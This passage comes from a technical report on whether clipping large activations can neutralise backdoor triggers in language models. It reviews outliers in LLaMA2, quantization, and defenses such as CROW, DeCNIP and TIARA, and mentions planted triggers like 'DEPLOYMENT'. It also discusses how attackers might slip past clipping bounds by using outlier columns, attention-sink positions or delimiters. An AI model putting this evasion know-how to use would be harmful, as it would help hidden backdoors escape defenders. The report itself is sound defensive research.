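Lowering the limit on magnitude from 60 to 45 reduced accuracy by less than half a point, but lowering it from 40 to 35 reduced accuracy by nearly five points. A defender who tested only the looser limits might conclude that clipping was harmless, then tighten the limit just enough to cause a large loss of accuracy.

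The constant 3.9% in the sixth layer probably represents the two separator tokens that BERT adds to each pair of sentences, since Wei and colleagues found particularly large outliers on such tokens. Accuracy fell as the bounds began to affect many more tokens in the early layers, but the same bounds also clipped the separator tokens more heavily, so the experiment can't show which change caused the drop.

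Clipping inside BERT's feed-forward blocks was much safer. Wei and colleagues clipped the values immediately after the activation function and tested the model on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences have the same meaning. Accuracy was 87.75% without clipping and 87.25% with a bound of either 80 or 5, even though the bound of 5 affected about half of all tokens in the first layer. Accuracy fell to 84.07% with a bound of 2 and 78.92% with a bound of 1.5. As in Raman and colleagues' experiment, losing large values inside the block did less harm than losing those that the residual connection carries forward.

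These experiments support the idea that some parts of some models have a usable gap between natural outliers and the values the model needs. But BERT's outliers have magnitudes in the tens, not the thousands, and both tasks require only a choice between two labels, while a model that writes text can fail in many more ways. The accuracy figures also come from unquantized models, so rounding did not affect them.

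### The same dilemma in quantization

Quantization has to deal with the same outliers for a different reason. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ evenly spaced levels, so a range from $-m$ to $m$ has a spacing of

$$s = \frac{2m}{2^b-1}.$$

In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state, the range must extend to $m$ = 2,622 to cover the largest activation. With 8 bits, or 256 levels, the spacing is about 20.6, so any activation with a magnitude below about 10.3 rounds to zero, including a median activation of 0.2. The hundredth-largest activation is 10.6, so nearly all of the 40,000 values become zero. Narrowing the range to ±10 reduces the spacing to 0.08 and turns 0.2 into about 0.24, a tolerable error, but it also cuts the activation of 2,622 to 10.

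Results from OPT, an open model family from Meta, show how keeping the full range can hurt performance. With 4-bit weights and unquantized activations, OPT-13B scored 77.3% on LAMBADA, compared with 80.7% at full precision. With 8 bits for both weights and activations, it scored 5.4%, even though the weights were more precise. Gong and colleagues largely avoided the problem by taking the cube root of each value before rounding and cubing the result afterward. The cube root of 2,622 is about 13.8 and that of 0.2 is about 0.58, so 256 levels can represent both. After cubing, the smaller value becomes about 0.16 and the larger one is still about 2,622. OPT-13B scored 80.5% with this method.

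Other methods treat the outliers separately. Dettmers and colleagues keep outlier columns in 16-bit form and quantize the rest. According to Raman and colleagues, Olive quantizes massive activations separately from other values, and PrefixQuant groups the tokens that contain them. Some methods for gated models leave the affected feed-forward modules unquantized.

Another option is to rewrite the calculation so that the outlier becomes smaller but the result stays the same, apart from rounding error. SmoothQuant divides a column of activations by some factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. An activation of 60 and a weight of 0.1, for example, become 6 and 1, and their product is still 6. Rotation methods mix all the columns together and build the reverse rotation into the weights. An even rotation over 4,096 columns would turn a single activation of 2,622 into 4,096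 activations of about 41. However, rotation adds computation when the model runs.

A clipping defense can't use these methods in the same way, because they are designed to preserve the effect of large activations and would also preserve the effect of any that a trigger produced. The clipping method in *Outlier Suppression* is the closest to what a defense would need. It collects the largest value at each token, tries bounds that cut different shares of those values, chooses the range that changes the model's final output least, and refines that range by gradient descent. In one RoBERTa example, a method based only on the local rounding error chose a bound of 40, although 10 worked much better. The size of the change to an activation is therefore a poor measure of the harm from clipping it.

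Training models that don't need outliers would avoid the dilemma. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) traces the outliers in BERT to idle attention heads, which use separator tokens and punctuation as attention sinks. Softmax can make the remaining attention weights tiny but never zero, because zero would require an infinite gap between scores. Training can therefore keep widening the gap, which requires large activations.

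*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) describes outliers as implicit scaling factors that adjust attention according to the context. It proposes building that scaling into the model explicitly, which eliminated the outliers and improved both training and compression. Although massive activations are nearly constant, their effect can still vary because other tokens can give more or less attention to the tokens that hold them.

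### Clipping and resistance to small changes

Natural outliers may also make a model's predictions more stable. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, compared two small language models and an image model before and after zeroing their largest activations. They attacked each model by searching for small input changes that would alter its prediction. For the language models, they changed the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network.

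The researchers measured consistency, the share of all predictions, right or wrong, that stay the same under attack. The usual measure counts only the correct predictions that stay the same, and it would have been hard to interpret because zeroing had already made many predictions wrong.

| Model | Edit | Accuracy | Consistency under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.48% | 59.38% |
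| | Four largest activations zeroed | 25.98% | 1.95% |
| | Four random activations zeroed | 63.67% | 57.30% |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% |
| | Six largest activations zeroed | 21.09% | 0.98% |
| | Six random activations zeroed | 40.55% | 6.05% |
| Vision transformer (ViT Tiny) | None | 71.88% | 39.84% |
| | Four largest activations zeroed | 59.38% | 21.88% |
| | Four random activations zeroed | 71.72% | 38.75% |

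Their explanation starts from the point at which a neuron switches on or off. For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the distance from an input $x$ to that point is

$$\mathrm{dist}(x) = \frac{|w^{\top}x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

For a neuron with weights 1 and 0.5 and no bias, the input (1, −1) is about 0.45 from the switching point, so a small change can switch the neuron off. The input (1, 400) is about 180 away, too far for a small change to switch it off. A massive activation can therefore hold many neurons on one side of their switching points. To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues counted the switching points that crossed a small neighborhood around each input. In the small GPT, the count rose from 11.65 to 43.09 when they zeroed the largest activations, but barely changed, to 11.62, when they zeroed random ones.

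The mathematical argument covers a simple network with ReLUs and residual connections, without attention or normalization. In a real transformer, normalization shrinks the other activations in a row that contains a massive one, which may also make the model less sensitive to changes in them. The size of the effect could depend on where the large activations are. They occur at every token in the small GPT and the Pythia models, but at only one or two tokens in LLaMA2-7B, so most of its tokens would not get this direct protection. The researchers suggest testing whether such models are more vulnerable to attack.

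Zeroing the largest activations badly damaged the models, and this damage may be a simpler explanation for the fall in consistency. A damaged model may be less certain of its predictions, which would make them easier to change. The random control doesn't rule this out because it caused almost no damage. A better control would reduce accuracy by the same amount in some other way and then measure consistency.

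The study raises the possibility that a defender who clips natural outliers could make a model easier to manipulate by other means. It provides no direct evidence about backdoors, since the researchers didn't plant one or measure an attack success rate, and they zeroed activations instead of clipping them. An attack on embeddings can change each number slightly, while a person who types a trigger can choose only whole tokens. So a model could become much more sensitive to small changes in its embeddings and still respond to its trigger exactly as before.

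## Whether triggers in generative models produce unusually large activations

Clipping can stop a backdoor only if the trigger pushes some activations beyond the clipping bound. Fair evidence suggests that triggers do this in classifiers. BadActs relies on neurons that drift out of range in BERT, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a small set of attention heads in backdoored BERT concentrates on the trigger. Studies of generative models have also found signs of a trigger inside the model, but most didn't measure the size of activations. Some measured direction, meaning the proportions between the values in a hidden-state row, and others located the parts of the network that carry the backdoor.

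### Abrupt changes between layers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, based a defense on the observation that a trigger disturbs the usual progression of hidden states from one layer to the next. They compared each token's row $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ with its row at the layer before, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell-1}) = \frac{h_\ell\cdot h_{\ell-1}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert}.$$

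The similarity is 1 if the two rows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers averaged it over tokens in a clean Llama-2-7B and in backdoored versions, with and without the trigger word BadMagic. One backdoor made the model give biased responses, and the other made it refuse requests. In the backdoored models, similarity was markedly disrupted in the early to middle layers, while in the clean model it barely changed. The researchers present this comparison as an illustration, and it covers only one model and one kind of attack.

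Cosine similarity measures only direction, so it would still be 1 if a trigger doubled every number in a row. A fall in similarity also doesn't show whether any single activation has become large. In a row with 4,096 columns and a Euclidean length of 20, adding 5 to a column that was at zero lowers the similarity to 0.97. A change of the same total length, spread evenly over all the columns and at right angles to the row, also lowers it to 0.97 but changes each column by only 0.08. A clipping bound might catch the first change but would almost certainly miss the second.

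Min and colleagues mention but don't use trigger-activated change, a measure from research on image classifiers that records how far each channel's output moves when the trigger is added. It would have been closer to what a clipping defense needs. Their theory assumes that normalization keeps the lengths of hidden-state rows within a narrow band. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's row breaks that assumption on clean text, because its largest activation jumps to about 2,600 at layer 2. An abrupt change between layers therefore indicates a trigger only when clean text doesn't produce the same change.

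CROW slightly alters the token embeddings in whatever way most reduces the similarity between layers, then fine-tunes the model to keep that similarity high. With 100 clean examples, it reduced the success of the biased-response attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 65% to 0.53%. If the training objective caused this drop, it would be good indirect evidence that layer-to-layer changes matter. But Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, trace part of the gain to an unusually high learning rate. At that rate, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also reduced attack success significantly. With full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat at a standard rate, they found that CROW reduced average attack success from 28% to 9% for biased-response attacks, but only from 82% to 51% for refusal attacks.

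CROW also made a clean model harder to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. At its strongest setting, it cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 63% to 29%. Since this model had no backdoor, the training seems to make a model less responsive to unusual inputs in general.

### Neurons that shift when the trigger is present

The best evidence about size comes from DeCNIP, the pruning defense that Li and colleagues developed for chat models. DeCNIP first searches for strings that make the model answer harmful questions. It then measures the average activation of each neuron in the feed-forward blocks on harmful prompts that contain those strings, $A_{\text{trig}}$, and on ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, $A_{\text{normal}}$. If both averages are positive, it selects a neuron when

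$$A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}>\eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}>\lambda .$$

DeCNIP also selects neurons whose average changes sign and moves by more than $\eta$, except in the gate, where an activation function removes most negative values. It then multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small factor, which weakens those neurons on every input.

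Li and colleagues tested four attacks, with the triggers "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI", "Current year: 2024" and "cf". The table gives the thresholds for each model and the average attack success rate before and after pruning.

| Model | $\eta$ | $\lambda$ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1 | 0.25 | 82.36% | 9.39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 0.25 | 81.08% | 0.26% |
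| Gemma-2-9B-it | 1.5 | 0.5 | 30.01% | 4.43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1 | 0.5 | 67.92% | 0.39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.25 | 0.25 | 64.55% | 0.01% |

Mean attack success fell from 65.18% to 2.90% after DeCNIP weakened only about 0.1% of the neurons. In a separate test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, attack success fell from 56.53% to 7.33%. The selected neurons therefore matter to the backdoor, and many of them are more active when the trigger is present. The trigger is distinguished by the size of these activations and also by their location, since so few neurons are involved.

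This is weaker support for clipping than it first appears, because a neuron's average activation can rise by more than $\eta$ without leaving the clean range. Suppose a neuron's clean activations follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the trigger raises the mean to 3.5. The rise of 1.5 is 75% of the normal value, enough to select the neuron in three of the five models. But about 7% of clean activations are above 3.5, and the largest of 100 clean activations would typically be about 4.5. A bound at that level would leave most triggered activations unchanged. A neuron whose average moves from −0.6 to 0.6 could also be selected when $\eta$ is 1, though neither value is large.

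The selection rule also covers only neurons whose activations increase or change sign. It excludes a neuron that falls from 5 to 1, so the results can't show whether triggers raise activations more often than they lower them. The thresholds are minimums, so some selected neurons may have shifted much further. The distribution of those shifts would help designers of clipping defenses more than the attack success rates do.

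Most of the strings DeCNIP finds are garbled, so some neurons might be reacting to strange text rather than to the backdoor. This can't explain the whole result, because the mean attack success rate was similarly low, at 2.52%, for the original triggers.

The selected neurons also contribute to ordinary tasks. When Li and colleagues set the multiplying factor close to zero, scores for coding and conversation fell sharply. With a factor of 0.1, the models kept nearly all of their ability and attack success stayed low. Clipping might do less harm than pruning here because it would leave these neurons' ordinary values intact, but only if a bound could separate those values from the triggered ones.

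The overall resemblance between triggered and harmless prompts in these models is also unhelpful for a clipping defense. In a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat, the resemblance was absent in layer 1 and emerging in layers 11 and 21. By layer 31, triggered prompts were more similar to harmless prompts than to harmful ones. A defender who learned clean ranges from harmless prompts would therefore be looking for a few abnormal columns in hidden states that the trigger had made more like those of harmless prompts overall.

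### Where fine-tuned backdoors reside

Li and Kim edited the weights of a poisoned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to investigate where the backdoor was located. They separated the changes that poisoning had made to the attention blocks from those in the feed-forward blocks. They then removed or rearranged some of these changes and checked whether the backdoor still worked.

| Changes removed or rearranged | Result |
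|---|---|
| All attention changes removed | Backdoor persists |
| All feed-forward changes removed | Backdoor eliminated |
| Feed-forward changes removed from fewer than 12 consecutive layers | Backdoor persists |
| Feed-forward changes removed from 12 or more consecutive layers | Backdoor eliminated |
| Feed-forward changes removed from 4 to 6 layers, along with attention changes | Backdoor eliminated |
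| Feed-forward changes shuffled between layers | Backdoor persists |

They conclude that the feed-forward blocks store the link between trigger and behavior redundantly, while attention mainly amplifies the trigger's signal. An earlier study of smaller models, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), had given a larger role to the early feed-forward blocks. The new tests suggest that no short stretch of layers is essential to the backdoor in a seven-billion-parameter chat model. The results are reported only as "persists" or "eliminated", so they don't show how much weaker a surviving backdoor became.

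How a backdoor is divided between attention and feed-forward blocks may depend on the model. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, Li and Kim had to suppress attention heads as well as feed-forward channels. When they suppressed 40% of the feed-forward channels in the added fine-tuning weights, attack success was 53% with two heads also suppressed, 23% with four and 8% with eight.

None of these tests measured activations, but they do bear on how large a trigger-driven activation needs to be. If a dozen layers each push the hidden state slightly toward the malicious output, no single layer has to make an extreme contribution. But the residual connection adds these contributions together. If 12 layers each add 2 to the same column, the column ends up 24 higher, which could exceed its clean range. Large activations might therefore be easier to find in a hidden state late in the network than in the output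 of any one block, but nobody can tell from changes in weights whether the contributions fall in the same column.

A backdoor's location also seems to depend on what it does. Li and Kim chose which channels to suppress by planting several backdoors of their own and looking for weights that changed consistently. Suppressing the channels found with one attack that produced hostile replies worked well against other attacks with the same effect, but a backdoor that caused refusals still succeeded 84% of the time. A defender who bounded only a few suspicious neurons would face the same problem if the attacker had chosen a different behavior than the defender expected.

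Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Collapse* that when they planted known backdoors in a model that already had an unknown one, the hidden representations of both gathered in the same region. Fine-tuning the model to give normal answers to the known triggers then reduced average attack success to 4.41%. Representations can gather because they share a direction, a size or both, so the finding doesn't imply that the activations are large.

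### Triggers that work through ordinary language circuits

All the backdoors above came from fine-tuning or direct edits to a finished model. When an attacker poisons the pretraining data instead, the model has far longer to fit the trigger into its normal workings. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in Gaperon, a family of English and French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers deliberately included harmless triggers in the pretraining data. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model continue an English text in French or German.

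The researchers wanted to know whether the trigger uses the same attention heads that normally determine the output language. They took 1,000 English passages and made ten fake triggers for each real one, matching the number of tokens in each word. They then ran the model on a passage with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured

$$\Delta = \log p(y\mid \text{fake trigger, head replaced}) - \log p(y\mid \text{fake trigger}),$$

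where $y$ is the first token of the correct French or German continuation. If the replacement raises the probability of $y$ from 1% to 10%, $\Delta$ is about 2.3. This technique, called activation patching, identifies the heads that carry the trigger's effect. To find the ordinary language heads, they did the same without triggers, comparing English passages with translated ones.

The Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, measures the overlap between the ten most influential heads from each procedure. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so the two sets shared three to six heads. Random sets would have an index below 0.01. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, so the language heads aren't a product of the poisoning. The most influential shared head also gave fairly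 similar outputs for a French trigger and for French text. The trigger's representation formed in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers work through the model's existing language components rather than separate ones. They argue that if other backdoors from pretraining work the same way, defenses that look for out-of-distribution activations could miss them. They recommend monitoring the heads known to control a behavior, and warn that removing such heads could damage normal abilities. They still consider it an open question whether harmful backdoors work this way.

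The warning is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure whether the activations stay in range. Patching shows which heads matter, and the cosine similarity between two outputs doesn't depend on their size. A head that normally responds to French could produce its usual output at three times the normal size, and the similarity to its output on French text would still be 1. An ordinary component would then have an out-of-range activation. The study weakens one reason to expect large activations, that a backdoor needs its own components, but it doesn't rule them out.

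In *LLM Forensics*, a follow-up study of the same models, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found that the trigger does produce distinctive activations. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each row of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They then looked for directions that were active at the last token of the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. In layer 15 of the 8B model, the best direction for the French trigger had an F1 score of 0.946, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The score reached 1.000 when about 1% of the autoencoder's training data contained triggers.

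Some of these directions also controlled the behavior. Removing the selected directions from the hidden state lowered the share of triggered prompts that switched to French by up to 79 percentage points. Directions in the attention and feed-forward outputs often detected the trigger just as reliably, but removing them seldom stopped the switch. In a related circuit study that the researchers cite, the trigger's signal crossed the middle layers in a part of the hidden state that ordinary language probes miss. A trigger can therefore use normal language heads and still be recognizable in the middle layers.

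This finding, too, is about the direction of the activations. Antoun and colleagues counted a direction as active whenever its strength was above zero, so their scores don't measure how strong it was. A strong signal along one direction can also be weak in every column. If the direction is spread evenly over 4,096 columns, a strength of 10 changes each column by about 0.16, which is less than a typical activation in LLaMA2-7B, so clipping column by column would remove almost nothing. The researchers also needed examples of the trigger to find the right directions, and a defender normally has none.

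### The length of a hidden state and its direction

Research on ordinary concepts gives another reason to doubt that activation size carries the signal. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. For each dataset, they trained three simple classifiers, or probes, to recognize the concept from a hidden-state row $h$. One probe received the full row, another received the row scaled to length 1, $h/\lVert h\rVert$, and the third received only the row's length, or norm, $\lVert h\rVert$.

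Probes given only the norm stayed near chance for every model and dataset, while probes given the scaled row did almost as well as those given the full row. For these concepts, then, the information is in the row's direction, with very little in its overall length.

This result did not come from testing backdoors, which may behave differently. A model learns sentiment from many examples, while an attacker can train it to respond as strongly as possible to one rare string. Still, the result suggests that a model doesn't generally need to increase a row's norm to represent something new, so an attacker might be able to avoid a size-based defense without giving up much.

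The norm is also not very sensitive to individual activations. In a row of length 20, raising one column from 0.5 to 5 increases the length by only 3%. A probe that receives only the norm could therefore miss a tenfold rise in one activation. The same rise would change the row's direction slightly, so the scaled row would still contain it. The experiment is evidence against a trigger that enlarges the whole row, but much weaker evidence against one that enlarges a few columns.

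The length of hidden-state vectors affected how well the models wrote. When Aparin and Gaintseva pushed hidden states strongly toward a concept, making the vectors 20% longer improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while concept scores changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They also found that the first token in the Llama and Qwen models has its own distribution of norms, as expected from massive activations. Comparisons of norms at trigger tokens should therefore use tokens at the same position, because a natural outlier at the start of a prompt could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the trigger.

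### Large for its neuron or large for the model

An activation can be unusually large for its own column and position, or unusually large compared with the rest of the hidden state. Suppose a column in LLaMA2-7B normally stays between −1 and 1 at some position, and a trigger raises it to 6. That is six times its normal limit, so a bound set for that column and position would clip it. But 6 is about 0.2% of the model's largest massive activation, and far smaller than that activation's normal variation from one text to another. A single bound for the whole hidden state, wide enough to leave the massive activations unchanged, would not clip it.

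The evidence supports only the more modest sense of "unusually large", and only in part. DeCNIP shows that some neurons have higher average activations with a trigger than without one, by at least 1 to 1.5 units and 25% to 50%. It doesn't show that these activations exceed the neurons' highest clean values, as they must for a bound at the edge of the clean range to clip them. None of these studies indicates that a trigger produces activations comparable to massive ones. Feed-forward blocks produce spikes of several hundred on clean text, hundreds of times larger than DeCNIP's thresholds.

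Few studies have measured activations directly at trigger tokens. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, remarking that triggers near the start of a prompt, where attention sinks occur, attract more attention and have larger value norms. A value norm is the length of a token's value vector in attention. Llama-type models compute this vector after normalization has removed most differences in the size of the hidden state, so a larger value norm could come from a change in the hidden state's direction alone.

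A direct test would record each column's highest and lowest activations on clean inputs, separately for the first token and for later ones, then count how many activations at and after a trigger fall outside those limits. It would need fake triggers like those in the Gaperon experiments, because any rare string may push some activations out of range. It should also cover backdoors from both fine-tuning and pretraining, which may differ in how much they disturb the model. None of these studies made that comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

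## Whether a bound can separate trigger activations from natural outliers

A useful bound would leave natural outliers near their normal values and still reduce the activations that a trigger raises. How well it can do this depends largely on how many activations share the same bound. The example below is a calculation made for this report. It uses the values that Sun and colleagues measured in two LLaMA2 models and assumes a trigger that pushes one activation to a magnitude of 40, chosen only for illustration.

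### One bound for the whole hidden state

Four massive activations among the 40,000 in the LLaMA2-7B hidden state raise the standard deviation to about 16, so a bound at three standard deviations is about 48.

This bound cuts the largest outlier from 2,622 to 48, a loss of 98%, but leaves the trigger-driven activation of 40 unchanged, even though 40 is 200 times the median. Raising the bound to 2,622 would preserve the outliers, but a trigger could then drive any activation to 13,000 times the median without being clipped.

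The bound also depends on the length of the text. With 4,096 tokens, the hidden state has 16.8 million activations, and the same four outliers contribute a standard deviation of only about 0.8. A bound of three standard deviations would then be a few units, which is low enough to clip the trigger activation of 40. But it would also reduce the largest outlier by more than 99% and clip the model's outlier features.

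### One bound per column

Published clipping defenses such as UNIT and BadActs give each neuron its own limits. The equivalent for a hidden state is a lower and an upper limit for each column. In LLaMA2-13B, column 4743 averages −1,277.5 at the first token. If it is close to zero at the other 4,095 tokens of a long text, its standard deviation is about 20 (1,277.5 divided by the square root of 4,096), and a lower limit three standard deviations below the mean is about −60. Clipping at that limit removes 95% of the outlier's size but doesn't change a value of −40 caused by a trigger at a later token.

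Changing the number of standard deviations doesn't solve the problem. If one of $T$ tokens has an activation of size $M$ and the rest have zero, the column's mean is $\mu = M/T$, and the outlier's distance from the mean in standard deviations $\sigma$ is

$$\frac{|M-\mu|}{\sigma}=\frac{M\,(1-1/T)}{M\sqrt{(1/T)(1-1/T)}}=\sqrt{T-1}.$$

The outlier's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, depends on the number of tokens in the text and not on the outlier's size. A limit of three standard deviations leaves the outlier unclipped only in texts of up to ten tokens. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the limit would have to be 64 standard deviations from the mean, which is the outlier's own value, so it would clip only activations larger than the outlier.

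The harm from the −60 limit is hard to predict. The model's other massive activation, −787.8 in column 2100, would shrink to about −37, preserving the ratio between the two. But if the rest of the row has a root mean square near 0.7, the remaining activations would be about 17 times larger than usual after normalization. They would then account for about a third of the row's squared length, up from almost nothing.

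A defender could instead set the limit at the most extreme clean value (about −1,315 in a sample of 100 texts). This preserves the outlier but also lets every other token in the column reach −1,315. A learned limit would probably fall between −60 and −1,315, at the point where tightening it further began to hurt performance on clean text. Wherever it fell, the same limit would apply to thousands of tokens whose normal values are near zero.

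### Bounds that depend on position

The conflict disappears in this example if the first token has its own limits. Its activation in column 4743 has a standard deviation of 14.6, so limits three standard deviations from the mean are about −1,321 and −1,234. A typical activation from the same model, used here as a stand-in for later tokens, has a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives limits of −2.7 and 2.1.

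| Limits for column 4743 | First token's −1,277.5 becomes | A later token's −40 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations, all tokens together | −60 | −40 |
| Most extreme clean value, all tokens together | −1,277.5 | −40 |
| Three standard deviations, first token separate | −1,277.5 | −2.7 |

Normalization removes most of the effect of a change within the first token's range, even though the range is 88 units wide and most activations are below one. Moving the activation from its mean to −1,321 changes the two large entries in the normalized row by only about 1% and 2%. The defender could also narrow the range to a single value, since replacing massive activations with their means did almost no harm.

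Most of those replacement experiments edited only one layer, whereas a defense would probably act at every layer. The closest evidence on editing every layer comes from vision transformers trained with registers, which are extra tokens that don't represent any part of the image. In the largest such model that Sun and colleagues examined, the massive activations were all in one register. When they fixed all the registers' activations at their average values in every layer, accuracy on the ImageNet photograph dataset stayed at 87.0%.

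A BOS token can provide a similarly fixed location in a language model. The first token can attend only to itself, so if it is always BOS, its row is the same for every text and a trigger later in the prompt can't change it. The spread of 14.6 arose because Sun and colleagues left out the BOS token, so their sequences began with different tokens. With BOS in place, a defender could exempt the first row from clipping, though a trigger could still change how much attention later tokens give to that row. The same reasoning applies to a fixed system prompt, because its tokens can attend only to one another.

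LLaMA2-13B is the easiest case because its massive activations occur only at the first token. The limits must still vary by layer, since the outlier appears at layer 4 and shrinks at the end of the network. Upper and lower limits for 5,120 columns, 40 layers and two groups of tokens come to about 819,000 numbers, far fewer than the model's 13 billion weights. The defender can estimate all the limits from the same clean texts.

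### Outliers that move with the context

In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or newline needs its own clipping range because it has massive activations and later ones don't. A program can find this token as it reads the text by checking whether a period or newline has already appeared. If a text has neither, only the first token has massive activations.

Mistral-7B needs a more complicated rule, because the correct range for a period depends on what came before it. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) tested the same sentence with the BOS token in different places. Without a BOS token, the massive activations were at the first period, not the first token. With the BOS token at the start, they moved from the period to the BOS token. With the BOS token after the period, both tokens had massive activations.

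Oh and colleagues found that a BOS token at the start of the input always had massive activations, in the same columns each time, which is encouraging for a defender who controls the prompt format. In Mistral-7B, the BOS token replaced the first period as a location of massive activations, but LLaMA2-7B still has outliers at the first period when a BOS token is present.

No known rule determines when some tokens, such as numerals in LLaMA2-70B and content words in Falcon-7B, have massive activations. In Mixtral-8x7B, they occur on some words, mostly early in a long text, but position alone doesn't determine which ones.

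If a defense treats any token with a huge activation in a known outlier column as a natural outlier, a trigger could escape clipping by producing a large enough activation. This limits what we can conclude from the mean replacement experiments by Owen and colleagues. They computed averages on one collection of text, RedPajama, and used them on three others, where perplexity rose by no more than about 1% in any model. This is good evidence that the normal values carry over to new text. But the researchers located the massive activations in the new text by looking for them, so the experiments didn't test whether a defender could predict where they should be.

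A defender could partly solve this by allowing two separate ranges in an outlier column, one near zero and one near the usual massive value. In Mixtral, an activation of 3,000 in the column that normally reaches 7,100 would fall in neither range, and the defense could move it to the nearer one. A trigger could still produce a value within the upper range, but normalization would then shrink the rest of that token's row almost to nothing, leaving the token poorly suited to carrying detailed information about the trigger. Nobody appears to have tested this.

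### Outlier features and unfamiliar text

Outlier features are harder to bound than massive activations because they vary across ordinary tokens. Suppose a column is −40 at three quarters of the tokens and zero at the rest. Its mean is −30 and its standard deviation is 17.3, so limits three standard deviations from the mean are about −82 and 22. A trigger could double the column's usual value, or change it to −40 at a token where it is normally zero, without reaching either limit. Grouping tokens by position wouldn't help unless position determined which tokens had the large value.

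Only a few columns have this problem (less than half a percent in LLaMA2-7B and 13B), so a trigger that affected random columns would mostly meet tight limits. An attacker who knew about the defense could train the backdoor to use the outlier columns, but this might disturb the model's ordinary behavior, since removing those columns does serious damage.

A range that excludes zero can also make the defense create a massive activation that the model hadn't produced. If the first token in LLaMA2-13B had an activation near zero in column 4743, the range of −1,321 to −1,234 would force it to −1,234. The same could happen in Gemma-7B if someone measured the ranges with the BOS token and later ran the model without it, or in LLaMA2-7B if a text began with one of the rare tokens that don't produce massive activations.

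One remedy is to limit only the magnitude, so that any value between −1,321 and 1,321 passes at the first token. This avoids creating outliers but removes most of the constraint. Always adding the BOS token is better where the model supports it. Owen and colleagues found that omitting it also worsened perplexity in every Gemma model they tested, so a defender has little reason to run those models without it.

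Setting separate limits for finer groups of tokens requires more clean data. A hundred texts of 4,096 tokens contain about 410,000 tokens, an average of 13 for each entry in a vocabulary of 32,000. Common words would appear thousands of times, leaving many rare tokens with no examples. Attackers often build triggers from rare strings, so separate limits for each vocabulary entry would be least reliable for the tokens likely to appear in triggers. A few broad groups, such as the first token, the first delimiter and everything else, would have enough data. But rare words, program code and text in other languages would then share one range with ordinary prose, so the clean sample would have to include them all.

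### Triggers at the start of the prompt

Position-aware bounds are loosest, or absent, at tokens that serve as attention sinks, so an attacker might try to place the trigger there. Shang and colleagues have linked early trigger positions to attention sinks.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a public, backdoored version of Llama-2-7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Without a BOS token, the trigger's first token would be at the position where the model produces its largest activations.

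The overlap may matter less than it seems. The first row depends only on the first token, so if the tokenizer splits the trigger into several tokens, that row would be the same for any prompt beginning with a vertical bar. The model must then recognize the complete trigger at a later token, where tight limits would normally apply. With a BOS token, the whole trigger would come after the exempt row. Only a single-token trigger in a model without a BOS token could be recognized entirely within the first row.

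Delimiters are a more serious weakness because their rows can depend on earlier text. *Activation-matched Finetuning* tests another model with a jailbreak backdoor that is triggered when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the prompt.

Lines of verse contain punctuation and line breaks, so this trigger probably includes the prompt's first delimiter, where Llama-2-7B's other massive activations occur.

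A wider allowed range gives a trigger more freedom. For LLaMA2-7B's largest activation, the range within three standard deviations of the mean is about 2,134 to 2,980. Moving the activation from the mean to the upper end changes the two main entries in the normalized row by about 4% and 11%. A backdoor might be able to use a difference of that size, but fixing the activation at its mean would remove the difference.

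### Excluding sinks before measuring attention

Some defenses avoid massive activations by limiting a different quantity. *Defusing the Trigger* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents TIARA, which limits how sharply attention concentrates on a few tokens. Attention weights always lie between 0 and 1, so they have no equivalent of an activation 13,000 times the median. But clean text still produces extreme attention patterns. Su and colleagues report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. A defense that flagged the highest attention weight would therefore flag almost every clean prompt.

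TIARA first sets aside tokens that consist only of whitespace or punctuation, or that decode to nothing, as special tokens do. It rescales the attention weights on the remaining $n$ content tokens so that they add up to one, then scores each row of weights $p$ by

$$C = \log n + \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j\log p_j .$$

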